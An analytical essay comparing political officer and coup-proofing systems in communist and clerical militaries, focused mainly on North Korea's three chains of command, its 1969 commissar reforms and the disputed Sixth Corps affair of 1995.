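# Political officer systems in the North Korean, Vietnamese, Cuban and Iranian armed forces

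## What political officers do and how four armies came to have them

A political officer is an officer or official whom a ruling party or leader places in a military unit to represent the party or leader rather than the military command. Political officers watch the unit's commanders, help decide who gets promoted and teach the troops whom to obey. Much of their work is more routine. In many Soviet units, talks with young soldiers about hygiene and drinking took up a disproportionate share of the political officer's time, according to *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981).

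The Bolsheviks gave the post of political officer its modern form in 1918, during the Russian civil war. Other communist parties copied it, and so did some of their enemies. The Chinese Nationalists kept political officers in Taiwan's armed forces for decades, and Iran's ruling clerics have a similar system. North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran all have political officers today, but they adopted them in different ways.

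### The ruler's problem

An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and rulers have good reason to fear it. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to earlier research that *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites.

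Coup-proofing is what a regime does to prevent a military coup. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Their rulers gave key posts to relatives and co-religionists, built a second armed force, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in 1970, was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

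Counterbalancing is coup-proofing by means of a second armed force that can oppose the first. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who stand beside the regular army, are an example. The political scientist Erica De Bruin also counts presidential guards and militarized police, in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. According to Hamilton College's summary of her research, the main effect of counterbalancing is to give some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. Political officers are a different remedy because they work inside the army's own units, and Quinlivan's list does not include them as a separate item.

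McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a strong army is as dangerous as the dilemma implies. In their model, a general of competence θ with resources m beats an opponent of strength x with probability θm/(θm + x). The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and an outside enemy has strength T. Let p be the general's chance of beating the ruler and q the chance of beating the enemy. A loyal general who beats the enemy keeps a benefit b, so loyalty is worth qb. A rebel must beat both the ruler and the enemy to gain the full benefit of ruling, set at 1, and loses c by trying, so a coup is worth pq − c. A coup is therefore better than loyalty only if q(p − b) is greater than c. A stronger enemy lowers q, and if the enemy is strong enough, no coup is worthwhile. The danger comes when the ruler and the general disagree about the enemy's strength. A ruler who overestimates T may give the general enough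 troops to make a coup worthwhile.

The model contains no political officers, but they would affect two of its terms, p and b. A commander who cannot issue orders alone has a lower p, and one whose career depends on a good political report has a b worth protecting. All four regimes have spent decades facing much stronger enemies, however, so under the model their armies might have stayed loyal even without political officers.

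### Commissars, deputies and committees

A political commissar is a political officer who ranks equally with the commander and shares responsibility for the unit. When Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed at Johnson South Reef in March 1988, the commissar of the Chinese frigate *Yingtan* took the captain's place and directed the fighting (Lim, *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, 2026). Under one-man command, the commander alone decides, and any political officer is a subordinate. In a Soviet regiment, for example, the commander, not the political deputy, signed even the daily orders for political training (CIA, *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces*, 1980).

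A party committee is a group of party members in a unit, usually including the commander and the political officer, that decides important matters collectively. A Chinese brigade's committee, for instance, votes on every major decision. A security officer is a military counterintelligence officer who watches the unit's members and reports outside its chain of command. The KGB's "special departments" did this in the Soviet forces, which gave Moscow a second stream of reports on the same people.

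The Soviet model alternated between commissars and one-man command. Leon Trotsky, who built the Red Army, needed the skills of former tsarist officers whom the Bolsheviks did not trust, so he put commissars beside them. His order in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918) required commissars to countersign commanders' orders. By signing, a commissar vouched only that an order had a military motive and not a counterrevolutionary one. If he merely thought the order foolish, he had to let it stand and complain to the council above. By 1925 more than three-quarters of corps commanders belonged to the party, and Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began to introduce one-man command in units whose commanders seemed politically reliable. It covered the whole army by 1931. Commissars returned in 1937, as Stalin purged the officer corps. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars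 Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) reduced them to deputies. In July 1941, less than four weeks after Germany invaded, the Presidium restored them in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) and made them and commanders equally responsible for their units' conduct in battle. It removed them again in October 1942. From then on a deputy for political affairs, the *zampolit*, served under the commander.

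Soviet leaders gave flattering reasons for these reversals. They said they brought commissars back in 1941 because war had made the commander's job harder. Connolly points instead to the collapse in Ukraine, where people welcomed the Germans as liberators. *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) acknowledged that the post had grown out of "a certain distrust for the commanding cadres", which the war had supposedly removed. Distrust does seem to best explain the timing of these changes. The deputy who replaced the commissar had less power but could still harm a commander, who needed a good political assessment to advance.

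In the Chinese template, a party committee leads, and the commander and commissar carry out its decisions as equals. The Chinese Red Army appointed its first commissars in 1929, according to *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013). That year, a party conference at Gutian established that the party commands the gun. In regiments and larger units today, Lim writes, a standing committee of five or six people decides all major issues, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The commander then handles the military side and the commissar the political side. In an emergency, the commander may act first and report to the committee afterwards. The commissar answers to the commissar at the next level up, not the commander, according to the US Army training command's *PLA Army Political Officer System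 Presents Vulnerabilities* (T2COM, 2025). China's communists have abandoned this arrangement only once, briefly in the late 1930s, and Mao Zedong restored it after disloyalty rose, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023).

When the two officers disagreed, a Soviet commander after 1942 could overrule the deputy and face the consequences later. A Chinese commander has to win the committee's support, which is slower and leaves no obvious way to break a deadlock between equals, but also makes it hard for one officer to lead a unit astray. The commander and commissar may not be equals in practice. Some scholars whom Lim cites think the commissar has always been the junior partner, because commanders and their military colleagues outnumber political officers on the committee. Even the formal rules are hard to establish from outside. Lim says the commissar gives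 the commander's superior a view of the commander's performance, while T2COM says the commissar reports only on loyalty and obedience to party policy.

### Four starting points

Soviet officers supervised the creation of North Korea's army. *Answering the challenges* (Lebedev, 2024) found that advisers came in the second half of 1946 to train what Soviet documents called "Korean formations". The army was officially founded on 8 February 1948. In a 1952 report excerpted in History News Network's *History of the North Korean Army (1952)*, American intelligence officers described it as Soviet in organisation and tactics but with Korean veterans of the Chinese communist forces at its core. A thesis by Kook-Hun Kim divides the founding cadres into Kim Il Sung's own group, the returnees from China, and Soviet Koreans who worked for the occupation authorities. Between them, the founders had therefore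 seen both the Soviet and Chinese models at work.

Vietnam's Communist Party set rules for political control of its army before the army existed. In 1935 its first congress decided that every guard unit should have a party representative beside the commander, and that the party committee or the higher command should settle any disputes between them. The army dates its founding to 22 December 1944, when the party formed a small propaganda and fighting team. The team soon grew into a company, with a commissar in each of its three platoons. The party began experimenting with this system early. In October 1948 it abolished the party committees from the centre down to the battalion and gave commissars full authority, but in 1952 it put committees back in charge. *Lenin's thought on political commissar regime* (2017), published in the Vietnamese army's National Defence Journal, gives this history.

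LeoGrande (1977), in *The Politics of Revolutionary Development*, calls the Cuban revolution the first socialist revolution to succeed without being led by a Leninist party. When Fulgencio Batista's dictatorship fell in January 1959, Fidel Castro's Rebel Army had only about 1,500 fighters, but nobody else could run the island. Its officers governed the provinces, carried out the land reform and taught political classes, work that the party did in other revolutions.

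Aníbal Escalante led the first attempt to build a ruling party in Cuba. He filled the new organisation with his comrades from the pre-revolutionary communist party, and it began ordering guerrilla veterans out of the armed forces for their "low political level". Castro met more than a hundred of the dismissed commanders, denounced Escalante early in 1962 and broke up the organisation. The Communist Party of Cuba was not founded until October 1965, years after unit commanders had fought in the revolution, and for the rest of the decade it was too weak to direct the army.

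When Ayatollah Khomeini and his followers overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979, they took over his armed forces. Like Trotsky in 1918, they needed the skills of officers they did not trust. They placed clerics in the army to watch and teach, and founded the Revolutionary Guards alongside it. Iran has no ruling party of the communist kind, so its political officers act for the Supreme Leader, the cleric who heads the state.

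### Five tests of loyalty

Loyalty is hard to observe in calm periods, so the useful evidence comes from crises. Five tests allow a comparison of the armies.

1. **Coups.** Did the army, or a large part of it, try to seize power? A regime can conceal a failed plot, or invent one to justify a purge, so quiet decades prove less than they seem to.
2. **Economic collapse.** Did units hold together and go on obeying when the state could no longer feed or pay them properly?
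3. **Repression.** Did soldiers use force against citizens when their rulers ordered it? Only a real order counts as a test.
4. **Purges.** Did officers accept the arrest or removal of a commander they admired?
5. **Succession.** When a ruler died or stepped down, did the generals leave the choice of the next one to others?

An army may be reliable in one situation but not in another. For example, troops who would never attempt a coup may still refuse to fire on a crowd.

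An army may be loyal to a leader, a party or a state. In ordinary times an observer can hardly tell which, because all three give the same orders. The difference appears when the leader dies or the party loses power. Officers loyal to a leader may feel they owe nothing to a successor, whereas officers loyal to a party will accept whomever it picks. Officers loyal to the state would serve even a government of the party's opponents, and most political officers exist to prevent that. Lim writes that the purpose of political work in China is to keep the army the party's and not the nation's. The teaching can change, as it did in Taiwan, where political officers once put the Presidents Chiang above the republic itself. According to Allen and colleagues, the system there lost much of its power after martial law ended in 1987, and its officers must now ensure loyalty to the state rather than to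 any party.

### What the sources can show

Much of what outsiders know about these armies comes from people with an interest in how they are portrayed. Defectors can describe offices and habits that no government would publish. The former North Korean diplomat Kim (2022), in *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army*, identifies sections of the party's headquarters by number and adds that military security agencies may tail and bug commanders but not political officers. Readers can seldom check such details. Kim was not a soldier, and any defector's direct knowledge ends when they leave. Defectors are most reliable on the routines they lived under, and much less so on what a leader was thinking.

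Intelligence analysts often work from incomplete evidence. In 1980 the CIA could not establish how two of the bodies that controlled Soviet officers were related, so its analysts inferred the relationship from protocol lists and the careers of two men who had moved between them. They marked such guesses with words like "probably", which other writers tend to drop when they repeat the claim. They also concluded that Soviet commanders and political officers had come to depend on each other, and Connolly reached the same conclusion a year later. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used material that Soviet authorities chose to print. Connolly relied heavily on *Red Star*, a newspaper under the political officers' own directorate, and the CIA relied on Soviet regulations and field manuals.

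Official histories are useful for dates, decrees and what a party wanted its officers to believe. The National Defence Journal article, written by a senior colonel, acknowledges that earlier Vietnamese designs had "downsides" but gives no example of a dispute between a commander and a commissar, and it judges the current design very effective. It also lists the Soviet decision to abandon commissars among the critical mistakes that brought down the Soviet Union. That claim is good evidence of what the Vietnamese army teaches, though not of why the Soviet Union collapsed.

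FAS's *The Founding of the Armed Forces*, a South Korean intelligence account, describes the Soviet military helping North Korea found an army from the start, beginning with a security force of 12,000 in October 1945. Lebedev, working from Soviet files, found that the occupiers at first distrusted the Korean police and confiscated most of their weapons. In Kangsŏ county, 136 policemen had two pistols and 20 swords between them. Lebedev's evidence suggests that the police became more military in 1946 because of a wave of grenade attacks and shootings, not because Moscow had planned an army all along. Researchers can use archives to check such accounts of the 1940s, but the four armies' own files on the later crises remain closed.

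## North Korea: commander, political officer and security officer in every unit

The commander of a North Korean division works beside a political commissar and a security officer, neither of whom answers to the commander. Each of the three reports to a different headquarters in Pyongyang. The army organized this way has about 1.28 million active troops, according to *Army of the Indoctrinated* (Hutchinson, 2022), a study for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea (HRNK), a Washington research group.

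### Three chains from one division

The command chain runs from the division through a corps to the General Staff, which plans operations and issues orders to the ground, naval and air forces. The General Staff does no political or security work, according to North Korea Leadership Watch's *KPA General Staff* (2018). The former diplomat Kim Dong Su describes its Operations Bureau as the real centre of command. Every corps follows the bureau's orders, and even the chief of the General Staff receives documents only through the bureau's director. The defence ministry supplies food, clothing, fuel and medical care but does not direct the division in battle.

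The commissar reports through the political department of the corps to the General Political Bureau, the head office of the army's political officers. Above the Bureau is the Organization and Guidance Department, which controls senior appointments in the ruling party and supervises its members, including those in uniform. North Korea Leadership Watch's *Organization Guidance Department and WMD Program* estimates that the party has about three million members. Gause's *North Korean House of Cards* (2015) puts the Department's headquarters staff at only about 300. Kim Jong Il, the son and successor of the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, took charge of the Department in 1974. He required its sections at every level to send daily reports to headquarters, which passed them to the leader's office overnight.

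The security officer's chain of command leads up to the Military Security Command. Gause puts the command's strength at under 10,000. Its officers hunt for spies and plotters, make arrests, and tap generals' telephones at work and at home. A general's driver or senior deputy also reports to it.

Researchers disagree about who controls the Command. Gause writes that it formally reports to the defence ministry but in practice reports directly to the leader. Hutchinson writes that the Organization and Guidance Department controls it through the General Political Bureau, though the leader also gives it direct orders. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) places the Command and the Bureau at the same level, both under the supreme commander. If Hutchinson is right, the security officers are a poor check on the political officers, because the Bureau, which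 is the political officers' headquarters, is above the Command.

| Level | Command | Political | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang | General Staff | General Political Bureau, under the Organization and Guidance Department | Military Security Command |
| Division | Commander | Commissar and political department | Security department |
| Regiment | Commander | Commissar and political department | Senior security officer and two or three others |
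| Battalion | Commander | Political instructor | One security officer |
| Company | Commander | Political instructor | Six or seven informants |

A company of about 120 soldiers has its own political instructor, but security officers are posted only down to battalion level. The battalion's security officer relies on informants among the troops. Gause gives a figure of six or seven informants per company, but he took it from a 1998 book by Yun Tae-il on the civilian secret police, so it may be out of date.

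The commander and the commissar both sit on the party committee, and the political department carries out its decisions. Hutchinson writes that the commissar chairs the committee in divisions and regiments. According to Kim Dong Su, commanders may not decide important questions of operations, training or administration without consulting the political side. A company has a party cell instead of a committee, and the cell's secretary serves part-time.

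The army's Reconnaissance General Bureau, which runs agents and hackers abroad, reports directly to the current leader, Kim Jong Un. Its command group still consists of a commander, a deputy and a senior political officer from the General Political Bureau, according to Collins (2026) in *The Reconnaissance General Bureau*.

### The purge of 1968–69 and the new commissars

Kim Il Sung announced the commissar system in a speech at a meeting of the army's party committee on 6–14 January 1969. North Korea has never published the speech. A lieutenant who defected to the South that March had a copy in his army study materials, and South Korean intelligence circulated it among officials. Miyamoto (宮本) translated it into Japanese in *［金日成］未公刊演説* ("Kim Il Sung's unpublished speech") and had to guess at garbled words and missing phrases. The text deserves some suspicion because it came through an enemy's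 intelligence service, but North Korean books confirm the speech's date and title and quote parts of it.

By then Kim had already removed the army's leaders. CIA analysts wrote in April 1969 that he had first replaced the defence minister, Kim Chang Bong, with Choe Hyon in the autumn of 1968. He then dismissed the chief of the General Staff, Choe Kwang, and O Jin U had that job by February 1969. In the Wilson Center's *Record of conversation conducted by Col. Białek with the USSR military attaché* (1969), a Soviet colonel tells a Polish one that the former defence minister is now a private and that Choe Kwang is "training" at a military university.

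Scholars still dispute why Kim turned on these men. North Korea's official literature blames military hardliners for the failed attacks on South Korea in 1968, and many South Korean scholars repeat this as the reason for the commissar system. In *1960년대 후반 북한의 군사모험주의와 당·군 관계 변화*, an article on the army's adventurism in those years, Ko (고, 2015) doubts that a few officers launched such a series of attacks on their own. The official version is also selective, blaming the hardliners for the failures but not crediting them with the capture of the American spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, which North Korea celebrates.

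The CIA's analysts believed that Kim wanted generals who would support his own risky policy, which was nearly the opposite of the official story. His speech fits their view better. He accused the purged men of being too timid, of telling troops not to fire on American aircraft and of disbanding light infantry units after the *Pueblo* affair. He also said they had thrown out thousands of officers, spent eight years digging a command tunnel and paving its corridors with marble, and built army factories to make shirts and plywood. He concluded that they had been preparing a counter-revolution, but his complaints do not prove that a plot existed, and he admitted that their "warlordism" had not yet matured.

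Kim Il Sung said the generals had stopped the political departments from reporting up their own line and made them report through the military staff. Party headquarters therefore learned about the army only from the people it needed information about. Kim's charge about reporting lines explains the shape of the system that followed. He repeatedly asked the assembled officers why they had watched in silence, and compared the army party's executive committee to a corpse.

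To remedy this, he put a commissar in every division and regiment, and a political instructor in every battalion and company. The existing heads of political departments stayed, so a division now had both a department head and a commissar. From then on, an order was valid only if both the commander and the commissar signed it. He also told political officers not to dominate their commanders, whose work they were supposed to support.

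According to Collins, the army had set up a separate security organ, the Political Safety Bureau, the year before. Two of the three chains in a division therefore took much of their present form within about a year.

On 19 January, five days after his father's speech, the 26-year-old Kim Jong Il gave a talk, *On Enhancing the Role of Party Organizations and Political Organs*, to officials of the Organization and Guidance Department and the General Political Bureau. Kim Dong Su quotes its description of a commissar as the party's representative, sent to an army unit. Jang (장, 2011) cites its claim that political and ideological superiority counts for more than superiority in military technology. The description of the commissar added little, because Kim's father had already said that the commissars represented the party. Ko cites the talk from a collection that Pyongyang issued in 1991, whose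 editors had good reason to improve the heir's early record.

### What political officers can do to commanders

Kim Dong Su writes that the General Political Bureau cannot order military operations, but can supervise commanders, reprimand and punish them, and replace those it considers disloyal or incapable. Hutchinson ranks the Bureau above the General Staff and the defence ministry because it manages the army's party organisations and personnel. North Korea Leadership Watch agrees that the Bureau has taken precedence since the 1970s, but adds that it must follow the General Staff on military policy and planning.

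The Bureau's power to replace people is limited. Kim Dong Su says that Section 4 of the Organization and Guidance Department makes the final decision on leadership posts at division level and above, while Section 13 supervises officers' conduct as party members. Gause gives the two sections the same numbers and similar work. The Bureau can therefore probably dismiss a battalion commander on its own authority but only propose the removal of a division commander.

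These accounts are only partly independent of each other. Hutchinson's description of the three chains relies heavily on an earlier book by Collins, and HRNK published both works. Gause and Collins also drew on interviews with North Koreans who had fled. The general picture is likely correct because the accounts agree, but their agreement is not enough to confirm the details.

According to Kim Dong Su, a commissar may also block an order that goes against the party's line. Hutchinson describes a stronger power, announced by Kim Il Sung in 1969, under which orders take effect only after the political officer has also signed them. The reach of either power depends on what counts as the party's line. Trotsky's commissars in 1918 could not block an order merely because it was foolish. A North Korean commissar seems to have more room to object, because Kim Il Sung treated even the army's shortage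 of mortars and howitzers as a breach of party policy, a standard that makes almost any military decision political.

Kim Dong Su claims that military security agencies may follow and bug commanders but not political officers. Gause seems to contradict this, reporting that the Military Security Command keeps agents inside the General Political Bureau. Both could be right, since having an agent in a headquarters is different from bugging a political officer, and Gause was writing seven years earlier. Hutchinson's version of the hierarchy would explain the immunity, because security officers who bugged the Bureau's people would be spying on their own superiors. But if the Command answers directly to Kim Jong Un, he can lift the immunity whenever he likes. The rule probably holds in ordinary divisions but is unreliable near the top.

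Political officers have supervisors of their own. The Organization and Guidance Department receives reports on them and inspected their headquarters in 2017. By March 2020 another party department, which Hutchinson calls the Military Government Guidance Department, was also working in the army. It can investigate generals' private conduct and monitor the heads of the General Political Bureau's departments. But a commissar may have no one watching him inside the division, where a commander has two watchers, so a plot he started would be harder to detect from within.

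### Self-criticism

Party members in the army must also report on themselves. Kim Dong Su says party cells hold self-criticism sessions every week and every month, and the larger party organisations in regiments and battalions hold them every quarter. A member confesses faults since the last session, such as skipped political study, careless talk or a bad attitude. Others add criticisms, and the group looks for a political cause and agrees on a correction. After an inspection by higher authorities, the unit holds a harsher meeting "of Ideological Struggle". Officers from division leadership upward attend 15-day party courses that include similar struggle meetings.

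In 1969 Kim Il Sung insisted that commanders were party members like any other and that anyone could criticise them. The weekly criticism sessions serve the regime by giving every member a regular occasion to mention something odd about a superior. Members also know that staying quiet will look bad if the superior turns out to be a traitor. But people who must confess and criticise one another every week can learn to confess trifles, and they have good reason to go easy on their colleagues.

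### Moving a regiment without permission

Suppose a division commander writes an order sending one regiment towards the capital without requesting permission. A lawful request would go through the Operations Bureau to the chief of the General Staff, who approves operations and training.

Under the 1969 rule, the order is invalid until the division's commissar signs it. The regiment's commander must then accept it and issue an order to the battalions, and the regiment's commissar must sign that order too. So four people have to consent. The head of the division's security department and the regiment's three or four security officers, whose job includes tracking unit movements, have to stay silent. In all, eight or nine people would almost certainly have to know that the move was illegal.

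Many more people would see it happen. If the regiment has three battalions of three companies each, the battalions add nine officers: a commander, a political instructor and a security officer in each. The companies add 18 commanders and instructors, and 54 to 63 informants. In all, between 89 and 99 people would be in a position to ruin the plan. The conspirators could tell most of them that the march was an exercise, but they would have to keep believing it until the regiment arrived. One telephone call up the political or security chain might be enough to stop the plan.

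The odds of keeping a secret fall quickly as more people share it. In a rough calculation, if each person keeps quiet with probability *s*, independently of the others, a secret among *n* people survives with probability *sⁿ*. With *s* at 0.95, a group of nine keeps the secret 63 per cent of the time, all 36 officers 16 per cent of the time, and all 99 people less than 1 per cent of the time. In reality, people do not decide independently. They are more likely to talk if they fear that somebody else will report first, and less likely if they are friends or have committed a crime together. The three chains therefore work best when officers in different chains distrust each other.

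There is good evidence that North Korean troops can move only with the signatures of both the commander and the political officer. Kim Il Sung required both in 1969, and Hutchinson describes the same rule in 2022, citing South Korea's unification ministry. The evidence that the security officer must also sign is much weaker. Hutchinson says that security officers watch unit movements and report on them, but not that they authorise them. Some accounts mention several signatures, which may reflect procedures at higher levels of command. Kim Dong Su says that papers for Kim Jong Un go to the chief of the General Staff, the defence minister, the director of the General Political Bureau and the director of operations.

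### Slow decisions, bribes and collusion

A commander who needs a second signature, and sometimes a committee's agreement, will act more slowly than one who can give an order alone. How much this would harm North Korea in a war is unknown, since its army has not fought a major war at home since 1953. Hutchinson worries more that units that lose contact with the leader might continue their existing tasks whatever is happening around them, because nobody lower down has the authority to change those tasks.

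The commander also has to make sure that the division's reports match those of the political and security officers, which Hutchinson calls a tremendous burden. The easiest way to do this is for the three officers to agree on a story beforehand, so the pressure to make reports match, which is meant to expose lies, can give them a reason to coordinate false reports.

Something like this seems to have happened on the Chinese border, where smugglers and people trying to leave the country had money for bribes. Gause reports rumours that the security agents who inspected border units had become too friendly with the troops. In April 2012 Kim Jong Un moved border security from the army to the civilian secret police. Officers of the Sixth Corps had faced accusations of more serious collusion in 1995.

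Corruption has also reached the supervisors' headquarters. In February 2020 the party publicly dismissed Ri Man Gon, the director of the Organization and Guidance Department, over abuses of power and corruption. 38 North's *Changes in the KPA High Command* (2026) describes a larger scandal that broke that year. Pak Hui Chol had since 2022 run the General Political Bureau's organisation department, which handled party discipline and appointments in the Bureau and the defence ministry. He and his associates sold posts in both places and cheated the state out of money and materials. They created what 38 North calls a "shadow hierarchy" inside the institution that vouches for officers' loyalty, though they did not challenge Kim Jong Un directly. Officers who buy their posts are indebted to the sellers, and a good political report is weak evidence of loyalty if it was for sale.

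Kim Jong Un responded by putting a trusted official, Jo Yong Won, back in charge of the Organization and Guidance Department. At a meeting on 29 August 2026, he also made the Bureau's director, Kim Song Gi, defence minister. Kim Song Gi is the first person in more than 30 years to hold both jobs. The General Staff still commands the troops, so the political and command chains remain separate. 38 North's analysts think the changes probably weakened the party department's control over the Bureau, though state media gave too little detail to be sure.

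At the same meeting, Yu Kwang U moved from head of the Military Security Command to the second-highest post in the General Political Bureau. His predecessor at the Command, Jo Kyong Chol, had led it for 16 years, according to 38 North's *North Korea Reiterates Party's Precedence Over the Military* (2025), but senior people have moved between the two bodies before. Such transfers can break up a corrupt circle, but a security chief who may soon work for the Bureau has a reason not to investigate it too closely.

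## North Korea: the Sixth Corps incident of 1995 and the army in the famine

In 1995, during a famine, North Korea's rulers arrested the leading officers of an army corps near the Chinese border, executed dozens of people and abolished the corps. Many North Koreans believe the officers were planning a coup. If they were, the system of three chains failed seriously, because several accounts put political officers among the plotters.

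### The end of the Sixth Corps

The Sixth Corps had its headquarters in Chongjin and covered all of North Hamgyong, the country's north-easternmost province. It had three infantry divisions, an artillery division and four rocket brigades, according to *Remembering the Coup d'etat in 1996*, published in 2011 by the Seoul-based news site Daily NK. Kim Yong Chun, a general close to Kim Jong Il, took command of the corps in 1994. He then oversaw the investigation that destroyed it, according to North Korea Leadership Watch's obituary, *MAR Kim Yong Chun (1936-2018)*.

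Accounts date the affair to 1995, 1996 or 1997, but 1995 fits best. Kim Yong Chun became chief of the General Staff in October 1995, so an investigation he ran as corps commander must have come earlier. Lee Chul-soo, an air force pilot who flew a MiG-19 to South Korea in May 1996, said he had heard that the army broke up the corps in April 1995.

The Ninth Corps replaced the Sixth. In one account, the army swapped a single division with the Fifth Corps and renumbered the rest of the Sixth, because the old number had become associated with rebellion. In another, the army dissolved the Sixth and moved only some of its troops to the Ninth. If the first account is right, the regime distrusted the corps's officers much more than its soldiers.

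### Coup, corruption or insubordination

Neither Daily NK nor North Korea Leadership Watch names a witness from inside the corps. The Washington Times (2024) interviewed a defector who was in Pyongyang at the time, but he spoke mainly about a different purge. The most detailed account appeared in the South Korean press in 2010. The four accounts differ on almost everything except the executions.

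| Account | Alleged offence | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily NK | A coup led by the corps's political committees | Military Security Command | About 40 executions and 300 other severe punishments |
| North Korea Leadership Watch | Malfeasance, and a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Il | The jilted lover of a staff officer | Execution of the command staff; execution or prison for other officers |
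| South Korean press, 2010 | A coup begun by the corps's commissar | Police tracing dollars | Arrests at a meeting at an airfield; about 40 executions |
| The Washington Times | A coup, or a dispute over profits from trade with China | Not stated | Loyalists stormed the headquarters; some officers reportedly burned to death |

In Daily NK's version, the plotters included battalion commanders, the province's party chief and the deputy heads of its secret police and ordinary police. They meant to start an uprising in North Hamgyong and then head for Pyongyang. The analysts Victor Cha and Nicholas Anderson add that the plotters were motivated by anger that Pyongyang would not send food to the region, and that their targets included Chongjin's port and nearby missile sites. The rebels would then have joined the neighbouring Seventh Corps.

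Oxford Analytica's *Regime change in Pyongyang cannot be ruled out* calls the incident the best attested of several alleged plots or mutinies. But many of the accounts may go back to the same few stories. Asia Times, for example, describes discontent among the political, command and security officers in words so close to Daily NK's that it probably adds no new evidence. Daily NK also reports that most North Koreans have heard of the affair, so a defector can sincerely repeat a rumour. Lee, the pilot, spoke within about a year of the events, but he too was passing on hearsay. He had heard that a political officer of the corps was in contact with South Korea, a claim the other accounts leave out.

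The corruption account is based on the corps's position on the border, where its officers helped supervise trade with China and may have kept more of the profits than Pyongyang would tolerate. The journalist Barbara Demick, who interviewed many people from Chongjin for a book about the city, thinks a coup plot is unlikely.

The case for insubordination rests mostly on timing. In the 2010 account, officers were running trade projects without their commander's permission. A new commander from Pyongyang threatened that business, and they may simply have defied him. Kim Yong Chun also had reasons to find something worse than defiance. His faction had lost a quarrel with the army's old guard in the late 1980s, Kim Jong Il had removed him from office, and he had been back for only a few years. After the investigation he became a vice marshal and chief of the General Staff. Tertitskiy (2018), in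 *KPA Marshal Kim Yong Chun dead at 82*, thinks he quite likely saved the North Korean state, but adds that questions remain about his part in suppressing the plot.

These explanations can overlap. The staff officer's lover reportedly told the authorities about both malfeasance and an assassination plot. The severity of the punishment does not prove that there was a coup plot. Yang Uk, a security specialist in Seoul, told The Washington Times that the security services treat a disloyal remark as seriously as a coup. The party's official obituary praised Kim Yong Chun for "defending leader Kim Jong Il unto death", which North Korea Leadership Watch reads as an allusion to the Sixth Corps. If that reading is right, the party regarded the affair as a political crime, but it might have used the same words if the officers had only stolen. Illicit trade is the most believable part of the story.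 Some of the officers may well have talked about acting against Kim Jong Il, but there is no good evidence of how far they got.

### Political officers among the suspects

According to the 2010 account, the corps's commissar began recruiting political and security officers in 1993. At the Lunar New Year of 1994 the corps commander refused to join them, and he died suddenly soon afterwards. Kim Yong Chun replaced him that March. If this is true, the conspirators were the officers sent to watch the commander, who was himself loyal. The two-signature rule would explain why the commissar needed him. But the account depends on a private conversation with the commander, which nobody outside North Korea can check.

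The evidence against the political officers is stronger than the evidence against the army's security officers. Daily NK and Lee both implicate political officers, but the security officials Daily NK names worked for the province's civilian agencies, not the Military Security Command. The claim that all three chains inside the corps joined a coup therefore rests mainly on the 2010 account.

If the claim is true, the three chains failed to prevent what they exist to prevent. Otherwise, the regime probably punished officers who had grown rich together, which would still be a failure of supervision. Smuggling on that scale would have been hard to hide from commissars and security officers, who must have missed it, ignored it or taken a share.

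The numbers also fit smuggling better than a long conspiracy. By the earlier calculation, 40 people would have only a 13 per cent chance of keeping a secret. In the 2010 account, the plot lasted about two years. A profitable trade could easily last that long, because everyone who knew about it had a reason to protect it.

The security chain is the most likely to have exposed the affair. Daily NK credits the Military Security Command, whose head since 1992, Won Ung Hui, had previously been a political officer in the air force. The lover in another account may have been the Command's source, in which case the two accounts agree. The police, the third candidate, were also outside the corps. None of the accounts credits the corps's own political officers.

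### The officers who had studied in Moscow

The regime was already suspicious of its officers. In the 1980s some of them had attended the Frunze Military Academy in Moscow, where they saw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. In the usual version of the "Frunze affair", a group of them planned to fire a live tank shell at the stand where Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il would be watching the parade of 25 April 1992. A defence ministry official who knew nothing of the plan replaced the tanks with others, and the parade went ahead. The authorities learned of the plot only later and executed the conspirators.

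Kim Kwang-jin, the defector The Washington Times interviewed, worked in finance in Pyongyang and remembers two or three months of terror in 1996. His English professor disappeared because her husband, a doctor, had studied in Russia. The authorities pressed her to divorce him and later executed him. They rounded up exchange students too. Kim dates the affair to 1996–97 and doubts that the officers planned a coup. He thinks it more likely that some Frunze graduates talked too freely about what they had seen.

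The two versions may describe earlier and later waves of the same purge, or one purge that somebody has misdated. Kim is a good witness to the fear and the disappearances, but he was not an officer and could not have known what the officers said to each other. Political officers get little credit in either version, since luck saved the Kims in the first, and in the second the regime condemned people for having studied in Russia without waiting for reports of disloyalty.

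North Korean writers later explained why Soviet influence seemed so dangerous. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of the lessons Pyongyang drew from the Soviet collapse, quotes a 2016 article by North Korean social scientists. They argued that the Soviet army could not save socialism because it had been "disarmed politically and ideologically". On this view, even a large, well-equipped army needs constant political work.

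### Hunger and the "military first" policy

North Korea's economy, like Cuba's, collapsed after Soviet aid ended. Floods and droughts made the food shortage worse, and the state's ration system broke down. The country had a little over 20 million people. *Saving Socialism* puts the deaths at nearly 600,000. Byman and Lind, in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), put them at more than a million, and some claims are as high as two or three million.

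Soldiers went hungry as well. Byman and Lind write that hunger and shortages hurt the army's morale. Daily NK reports chronic malnutrition, with soldiers living at times on corn kernels and salty soup, though it was describing the years up to 2011 and not the worst of the famine. Hutchinson lists theft of supplies, abuse of the public and desertion among the army's later disciplinary problems. Despite these problems, there is little sign that any large unit turned against the government, apart from the Sixth Corps and a rumoured plot in the Seventh in 1993.

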